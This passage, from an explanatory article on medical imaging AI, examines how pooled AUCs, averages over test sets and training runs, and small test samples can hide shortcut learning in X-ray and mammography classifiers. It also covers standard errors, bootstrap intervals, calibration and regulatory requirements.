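| Balanced between countries | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
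| Balanced, screening exams only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

The pooled AUC ranks the networks in the opposite order to the AUC in either country, so a developer who chose by the pooled figure would have picked the network that was worst in both. The US differences are uncertain because there were only 102 cancers, but the UK improvement from balancing is better supported.

The pooled AUC also depends on who is in the test set, even if the networks and their scores stay the same. If each country had supplied half of the cancers and half of the non-cancers, all four kinds of pair would count equally. The original network would then have a pooled AUC of about 0.83, slightly lower than in either country, and the balanced network would have one of about 0.89. Tsue and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the share of UK exams in the test set. The original network's AUC rose until the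 share reached about 30%, then fell.

Pooling can inflate the AUC within a single hospital too. For the network with balanced training, the AUC on US exams was 0.861 for screening and 0.862 for diagnostic exams, but 0.903 for both together. Cancer was about eleven times as common among the diagnostic exams. Exam type is arguably a legitimate cue, because a woman referred with a lump is more likely to have cancer. Tsue and colleagues recommend separate results even in such cases, and they are right, since her doctor already knows about the referral and the network is useful only for what it adds to that knowledge.

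### A recognisable source does not always inflate the result

In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (July 2026), Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues tested whether adding cancer cases from other collections helps a screening network. Their main data were 5,997 exams from Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, of which 149 were suspicious. They kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. With the Canadian data alone, the AUC was 0.737.

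They then added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection, from a US collection of scanned films, or from both. On the same Canadian test images, the AUC fell to 0.644, 0.640 and 0.620. At a fixed cut-off, the network caught between 53% and 55% of suspicious images, down from 66%. With a classifier trained to recognise the source, the same fixed image network told the three collections apart with an AUC of 0.9998.

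They conclude that the added cases pushed the classifier towards detecting the source. Their results on the mixed test sets don't fit this explanation, although it is plausible because every added image was abnormal and every normal image was Canadian. The mixed sets kept the Canadian normal images and added abnormal ones from the outside collections. A classifier that used the source would have scored the outside images above nearly all the Canadian ones, giving a pooled AUC close to 1, but the actual values were between 0.648 and 0.653.

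A source that was almost perfectly recognisable hardly inflated the results, possibly because the researchers kept the version of each classifier with the best AUC on validation images. If those images were all Canadian, this choice would have favoured versions that had not yet learned the source. The size of any inflation therefore has to be measured from the pairs themselves, not inferred from how recognisable the source is. The fall on the Canadian images is well supported even without this explanation, although the statistical tests overstate its certainty by treating the four views of each exam as independent.

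### Averages within one hospital

Reporting each hospital's results separately removes the comparisons between hospitals, but each result is still an average over that hospital's patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,800 networks trained on four chest X-ray collections to detect any abnormal finding, and tested them on a fifth collection, from Boston. Networks that were more accurate on data from their original collections were usually more accurate on the Boston data too, with a correlation of 0.86. Researchers often take such a correlation as a sign that shortcuts are rare.

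They then searched for the Boston images with the lowest correlation. In a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60, so networks that did better on images from the same source as their training data tended to do worse on this subset. To guard against a chance result, they chose the images using some of the networks and measured the correlation on others. In random subsets of the images, the correlation stayed strongly positive.

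Wrong labels could explain part of this, because a better network disagrees with a wrong label more often. Salaudeen and colleagues reject general difficulty and label noise as the cause because the most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero. This is not conclusive, because a subset could combine a few thousand wrong labels with many images on which all the networks perform alike. Their result is better evidence that an overall correlation can hide large exceptions than that shortcuts cause all of them.

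Splitting the results by a single characteristic, such as race, can also point to the wrong cause of errors, because patient groups overlap. In *Multivariate Analysis on Performance Gaps of Artificial Intelligence Models in Screening Mammography*, Zhang, Brown-Mulry and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell abnormal patches of breast tissue from normal ones, with an overall AUC of 0.975. When they compared one characteristic at a time, nearly all groups differed significantly, including races and age groups. When they considered race, age and breast density together, only dense tissue still raised the risk of a false alarm. The risk was about 2.5 times as high in the densest breasts as in the least dense.

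### Opposite results that average to 0.5

Some summaries average results over test sets because a robust network should do well on all of them. The supervised network trained with symbols has an AUC of 1.000 on the shortcut test set and 0.001 on the adversarial one, for an average of 0.50. A network that had learned nothing and gave every X-ray the same score would also average 0.50. The average therefore hides the supervised network's ability to detect disease on clean images.

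In the simple model, the average of F((d + b)/√2) and F((d − b)/√2) approaches 0.5 as b grows, however large d is. Even at less extreme values, the average can't distinguish reliance on the shortcut from lack of skill. The fine-tuned CLIP-style network trained with symbols has AUCs of 0.897 and 0.648, which average 0.77. A network that ignored the symbol and had an AUC of 0.77 on both sets would have the same average but need a different remedy.

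The average of the two AUCs also doesn't estimate the AUC on a balanced test set, where half of each class has the symbol. In half of the pairs from such a set, both images or neither have the symbol, so the network has to rank them by the lungs. If the symbol added the same amount to every score, the supervised network would have a balanced AUC of about 0.69, well above 0.50. A paper that reports the average should at least report the difference between the two AUCs beside it.

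### A mean that may describe none of the networks

For networks trained to detect drusen with a filter as the shortcut, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* reports a mean AUC of 0.74 on the inverted set, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over five training runs. Very different sets of five networks fit that description:

- 0.81, 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.47
- 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.58 and 0.58
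- 0.93, 0.84, 0.74, 0.64 and 0.55

Both sets of values are invented, because the paper gives only the mean and the standard deviation. In the first set, four networks partly resist the shortcut and one does worse than chance. In the second, no network is within 0.10 of the mean. A hospital would want to know which set it was dealing with, because it would install only one network, which might be the one at 0.47.

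An ordinary test would not help choose between the trained networks, because the standard deviation across runs was only 0.01 on scans without the filter. The best remedy in the study cut the standard deviation on the inverted set to less than 0.01, so every run produced a usable network. That consistency may be as valuable as the remedy's higher mean.

The mean is more informative when the runs agree, as they did for pleural effusion and sex. Testing any one of the five networks would have led to much the same conclusion there.

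Comparing runs that share a random seed shows how consistent a difference is, and separate means do not. *ReuScope* (2026) compared networks that classify images from a swallowed camera, trained on either a full collection or a smaller selection from it, with the same ten seeds for both. The smaller selection gave a higher mean AUC with all ten seeds, by 0.036 on average. Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers per class at a fixed decision rule, was lower with seven of the ten, by 0.012 on average. The average of the two measures, which the study also reports, rose by about 0.012. This combined score hides a consistent gain in ranking (AUC) and a possible loss in decisions (balanced accuracy).

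### A results table that keeps the parts visible

This table shows one way to report a test for a single cue, using invented numbers. Each row gives one finding at one hospital in one training run, and the last column gives the AUCs of a control trained with the same random seed.

| Finding | Hospital | Positives / negatives | Run | Real | Shortcut | Adversarial | Control: real, shortcut, adversarial |
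|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | A | 60 / 340 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 |
| Edema | A | 60 / 340 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.85, 0.86, 0.85 |
| Edema | B | 45 / 255 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82, 0.82, 0.81 |
| Edema | B | 45 / 255 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.81, 0.82, 0.81 |
| Atelectasis | A | 90 / 310 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Atelectasis | A | 90 / 310 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.75 |
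| Atelectasis | B | 70 / 230 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.64 |
| Atelectasis | B | 70 / 230 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64, 0.65, 0.64 |

The network from run 2 relies heavily on the cue for edema at both hospitals, while the network from run 1 hardly uses it, even though their AUCs on the real set are identical. Averaging over all eight rows hides this difference, because the resulting AUCs of 0.77, 0.81 and 0.69 suggest mild reliance on the cue throughout. The cue does not explain the low values for atelectasis at hospital B, because the control performs just as poorly there.

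A study that also pools the hospitals should add two cross-hospital AUCs for each finding, one comparing positives from A with negatives from B and the other comparing positives from B with negatives from A. If there are many findings, the full table can go in an appendix. According to *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI already recommends that authors describe their evaluation data, thresholds and uncertainty, so much of this material should exist.

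Averages are still useful when they match the decision being made. A pooled AUC suits a service that ranks women from several hospitals in one queue, if the test set has the same patient mix and cancer rates as the service will have. Tsue and colleagues' test set does not match them, because its UK collection was enriched to 31.4% cancers.

To find out how a model does at a typical hospital, it is better to compute the AUC within each hospital and then average the results, which leaves out comparisons between patients at different hospitals. *COMBIO* (2026) did this for a score that predicts death from routine blood tests. Across 112 hospitals, the average AUC was 0.704, and the middle half of the hospitals had AUCs between 0.674 and 0.725. The paper estimates that 55% of the variation between hospitals was real rather than chance, and recommends testing the score locally before using it.

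The mean over training runs is the right figure for choosing a training method because it estimates the expected result of another run. But a hospital about to install one trained network needs the results for that particular network.

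## How large must a difference be, and what can a good result not show?

Palepu and Beam tested on 234 X-rays. Another 234 from the same hospital would have given slightly different AUCs for the same network. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation, and the usual margin for it is about two standard errors.

### How precise is an AUC from 234 X-rays?

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error. For an AUC of A from P positives and N negatives,

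SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N).

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. For planning a study, Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A).

*Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) lists how many of the 234 X-rays are positive for each finding. Atelectasis is the most common of the five findings, with 80 positives and 154 negatives. At an AUC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739 and Q₂ is 0.781, which gives a standard error of 0.029. The table applies the same formula to the other findings.

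| Finding | Positives | Negatives | Standard error at an AUC of 0.85 | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 80 | 154 | 0.029 | ±0.06 |
| Cardiomegaly | 68 | 166 | 0.031 | ±0.06 |
| Pleural effusion | 67 | 167 | 0.031 | ±0.06 |
| Edema | 45 | 189 | 0.037 | ±0.07 |
| Consolidation | 33 | 201 | 0.043 | ±0.08 |
| Pneumothorax | 8 | 226 | 0.086 | ±0.17 |

Palepu and Beam did not test pneumothorax. This set would be a poor choice for testing reliance on chest drains because the margin in the last row is so wide that its upper end is above 1, the highest possible AUC.

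The true margins are probably a little wider than these, because the formula treats the X-rays as independent and 31 of the 200 patients supplied two or three each. Halving a standard error takes about four times as many patients. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) simulated test sets of different sizes from 12 real classification tasks. With 1,000 images, the typical 95% interval for AUC was still more than 0.05 wide.

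Even so, 234 X-rays are enough to establish the main results of the symbol experiment. The fine-tuned CLIP-style network trained with symbols had its smallest gap on atelectasis, where its AUC was 0.726 on the shortcut set and 0.567 on the adversarial set. This 0.159 difference is 2.9 standard errors, even if we treat the two sets as separate groups of patients. For effusion, the difference is more than eight standard errors, and the supervised network's gaps are even larger.

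Smaller differences are much less certain. On the real set, the supervised network trained with symbols had an AUC of 0.867 for atelectasis, and its control had 0.807. By the same calculation, that difference of 0.060 is only 1.4 standard errors. The CLIP-style network's adversarial AUC of 0.567 is also within two standard errors of 0.5, so the network may have ranked those X-rays no better than chance.

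### Comparing AUCs from the same patients

These calculations ignore the fact that the test sets share their patients, so much of the luck in drawing the sample cancels out in the difference between two AUCs. Writing r for the correlation between two AUCs, the standard error of their difference is given by

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂.

Hanley and McNeil warn that their published sample sizes for comparing two AUCs do not suit studies that use the same cases for both. Their follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), provides a correction that they say can make the comparison considerably more sensitive.

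The correction could matter for the supervised control, whose AUCs for consolidation were 0.886 on the shortcut set and 0.902 on the adversarial set, each with a standard error of about 0.037. If r is 0, the difference of 0.016 is only 0.3 standard errors of the difference. If r is 0.98, which is plausible because the symbol hardly changes the control's scores, the same difference is about 2.1 standard errors. The AUCs alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the symbol had a small real effect.

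With the individual scores, a tester can estimate r. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) describes the standard method. For each positive X-ray, the tester finds the share of negatives it outscores, and for each negative, the share of positives that outscore it. The tester then calculates the standard error of the difference from how these shares vary together across the two test sets, without assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

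The basic DeLong test also treats X-rays as independent. When some patients have several, it is safer to resample whole patients, a form of the method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 patients at random from the 200, allowing repeats, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take every X-ray of each drawn patient, with and without the cue, and compute the shortcut and adversarial AUCs for the network and its control.
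3. Subtract the control's gap between the two AUCs from the network's gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

This version is called the percentile bootstrap, and André and colleagues found it the most robust of the methods they compared. It still fails at the extremes. If a network ranks every pair correctly, every resample gives an AUC of exactly 1 and the interval has no width, even though the network might well misrank a pair in another sample of patients.

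### Variation between training runs

A narrow interval from resampling patients applies to only one trained network. Retraining the same design with another random seed gives a different network, and adding test images does not measure how different it might be.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collects results from studies that trained medical classifiers repeatedly. The standard deviation of the AUC across runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. At 0.024, the difference in AUC between two networks, each trained once, has a standard deviation of 0.034 from training alone. These studies used test sets of fewer than 200 cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger ones.

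Variation can be far greater on a test designed to expose shortcuts. For the drusen networks, it was 0.15 on the inverted set and 0.01 on ordinary scans. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes a similar problem with ten networks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that differed only in the random seed for their final stage of training. They behaved differently on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the standard test did not reveal this.

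Palepu and Beam trained only one network of each kind, so variation between training runs could affect their comparison. If their adversarial AUCs varied as much between runs as the drusen results did, the difference between two networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.21. After fine-tuning, the CLIP-style network led by 0.636, about three times that, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the lead. Before fine-tuning, it led by 0.164, a difference that could easily disappear in another run.

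Published comparisons often don't account for either kind of uncertainty. According to Sanchez and colleagues, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) estimated that in 86% of classification papers, the claim that one method outperforms another had more than a 5% chance of being false, even before counting variation between training runs.

### Many findings, and results that show no difference

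Testing more findings makes a false alarm more likely. If a network ignores the cue, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With all 14 CheXpert labels, the chance is 51%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of five findings has to pass at the 1% level. The CLIP-style network's gap for atelectasis still passes, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 0.3% of the time.

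A stricter threshold also makes reliance on a shortcut easier to miss, which is a problem when the aim is to show that a network is safe. As Hanley and McNeil point out, a small study that finds no significant difference may have missed one. It is better to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. If a hospital can tolerate a fall of 0.03 between the real and adversarial sets, the whole confidence interval for the fall should lie below 0.03.

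### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Larger samples don't help if the tester chose the wrong cue. A network that passes a test using the letter E as the cue may still rely on a scanner's noise pattern. People may not be able to see the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* cites work in which networks predicted race from several types of medical image, although human experts could not see any sign of it.

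One response is to look for groups of patients on whom the network does badly, then investigate what they have in common. This is difficult when the hospital has no record of the scanner, the image quality or the patient's age. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, a method that estimates such characteristics from the image itself. CAPRA corrects the estimates using a small set of images with reliable records, then compares the diagnostic network's performance across the estimated groups.

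On retina images, CAPRA's groups matched the most important recorded characteristic in 83.3% of cases, compared with 37.4% for ExMap, an earlier method that groups images by their heatmaps. Performance varied most with age on the retina images and with the lesion's position on the body in skin photographs.

CAPRA did less well on chest X-rays. Its groups matched the direction of the X-ray beam, front-to-back or back-to-front, in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.2% for ExMap and 72.2% for a simple grouping by image features. But ExMap's groups exaggerated the performance gap much more. The gap was 63.1 points with ExMap, 22.5 with CAPRA and 6.3 with the true records. A more basic limitation is that developers still have to name the characteristics in advance, so CAPRA can replace a missing record of age but will not discover a cue that nobody included.

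In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) group images by how much of each consists of broad shapes and how much of fine detail, without naming any characteristics. They then compute the AUC in each group. For pleural effusion on NIH images, the network had an AUC of 0.645 in the worst group. When they divided the same images by age, sex or view, no group had an AUC below 0.824.

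The figure of 0.645 is uncertain. It equals the AUC reported for the outliers, a group made by merging all clusters of fewer than ten images. If that group contained 30 images, half of them positive, the standard error would be about 0.10. The worst of several groups is also likely to have scored low partly by chance. Nor was the outliers' AUC consistently low. On PadChest, it was higher than average for two of the three findings, and on CheXpert, the source of the training data, it did not stand out.

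Halimi and colleagues could not readily explain the weak groups by visible or demographic differences, so their method can identify suspicious images without identifying the cause. It would probably miss a cue as small as a single letter, which hardly changes an image's overall balance of coarse and fine detail. Both methods are more useful for suggesting what to test than for showing that a network doesn't use shortcuts. If a weak group shares a scanner or a type of tube, the tester can add that cue to images, or select images with and without it, and directly measure how much the network relies on it.

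### Removing one shortcut can leave others

The COVID-19 X-rays contained several cues. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues examined responded to text markers, and performance changed when the researchers swapped the text between positive and negative X-rays. Heatmaps also highlighted the corners of the image and the diaphragm, according to an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Erasing only the markers would have left a network with other ways to tell the sources of the X-rays apart.

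DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second dataset, from a single region, which they had expected to contain fewer misleading cues. Those networks lost a similar amount of performance on outside data, so a cleaner source was not enough to prevent the drop. This isn't direct evidence that a network switches from one cue to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the source of the carton watermark test, provides better evidence from photographs. It found that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others. *MiMu* (2025) cites this result as a reason to tackle several shortcuts together.

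A developer who removes a cue from the training data should therefore repeat the tests for every suspected cue, not just the one removed. Better data collection can weaken many cues at once, including unknown ones. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. A model can then predict the diagnosis much less well from the hospital, or from any cue that merely identifies it.

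The real test set can contain shortcuts too. Of the 234 Stanford X-rays, 107 show a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. In CheXpert's training data, 64% of the images positive for edema are labeled as showing a device, compared with 48% of the rest. By the formula for a cue on its own, a classifier that used only the presence of a device would get an AUC of about 0.58 for edema.

Devices, like the text printed on some X-rays, do not distort the comparison between the three sets. But the AUC on the real set, and the skill estimated from it, may include some reliance on devices. A tester can check this by comparing positives only with negatives that match them on whether a device is present. This makes the groups smaller and the AUCs less precise, which is a serious problem with only 45 edema cases.

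### The same AUC with many more false alarms

Suppose a hospital starts stamping a letter on every X-ray, and the letter raises a network's score by 0.20 whether or not the patient has edema. The table shows invented scores for ten patients.

| X-rays | Four patients with edema | Six patients without edema |
|---|---|---|
| Without the letter | 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.32, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 |
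| Letter on every X-ray | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.55, 0.52, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 |

The order of the scores is the same in both rows, so the AUC stays at 23/24, or 0.96. But at a cut-off of 0.5, the network originally finds three of the four edema cases with no false alarms. With the letter, it finds all four but also flags three of the six healthy patients. At that rate, it would raise 475 false alarms among 1,000 patients of whom 50 have edema.

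This network's AUCs of 1.00 on the shortcut set and 0.77 on the adversarial set show that it relies on the shortcut, but a hospital can't tell from them how many healthy patients the network would flag. Hanley and McNeil note that AUC doesn't account for how common the disease is or how serious each type of error is.

A study should therefore also report the share of positives caught and the share of negatives flagged, at a cut-off chosen on unaltered images. Readers can combine these with the hospital's own disease rate to calculate the share of flagged patients who are ill, which is 50 out of 525 in the example.

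If the scores are meant as probabilities, the study should also report calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match the actual rates. The average score in the first row is 0.41, close to the true share of 40%, but in the second row it is 0.61. Calibration can also vary between training runs, as it did for two of the retinopathy networks.

### A worst case is not a forecast

An adversarial set is designed so that every healthy patient has the mark and no sick patient does, a pattern that no hospital produces. This makes reliance on the mark easier to detect with few patients, but the result gives little information about how often the network will fail in practice.

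An estimate for a particular hospital depends on how often the cue appears there. If a share p of positives and a share q of negatives have it, then

AUC = p(1 − q) × AUC(shortcut) + (1 − p)q × AUC(adversarial) + [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] × AUC(real).

This assumes that the network ranks two X-rays equally well whether both have the cue or neither does, which was apparently not true of Boland and colleagues' moving square. The table applies the formula to pleural effusion for the two fine-tuned networks originally trained with symbols. The middle two rows are new estimates.

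| Where the letter appears | CLIP-style | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| On no X-rays | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| On 10% of positives and 10% of negatives | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| On 10% of positives and 30% of negatives | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| On every negative and no positive | 0.595 | 0.000 |

The CLIP-style network loses almost no performance when the letter is rare and unrelated to the disease, despite its poor AUC on the adversarial set. The supervised network loses more, but far less than it does on the adversarial set. Average performance can still hide a serious risk to particular patients, such as those with an untreated pneumothorax.

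Test images that imitate a realistic change can give better forecasts than adversarial sets. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) used edited images to predict how classifiers would perform on X-rays from a different scanner or from patients of the other sex, then compared the predictions with results on real images. On the Spanish PadChest collection, the predictions had the right direction for every combination of model and scanner change, and for 83% of the combinations involving a change in patient sex. Predicting the direction is easier than predicting the size, but adversarial sets are not designed to predict even the direction.

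### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI-based medical devices for approval, according to André and colleagues. These intervals show how precise an estimate is, but the interval around a network's AUC on ordinary test images can be narrow even if the network relies heavily on a shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* mentions the EU's AI Act, World Health Organization guidelines and FDA oversight, all of which stress robustness, fairness and transparency. These broad goals do not specify which patient groups or misleading cues to test. Developers can make their results easier to judge by reporting the cues they tested, the number of patients in each group, and any cues they suspected but could not test.
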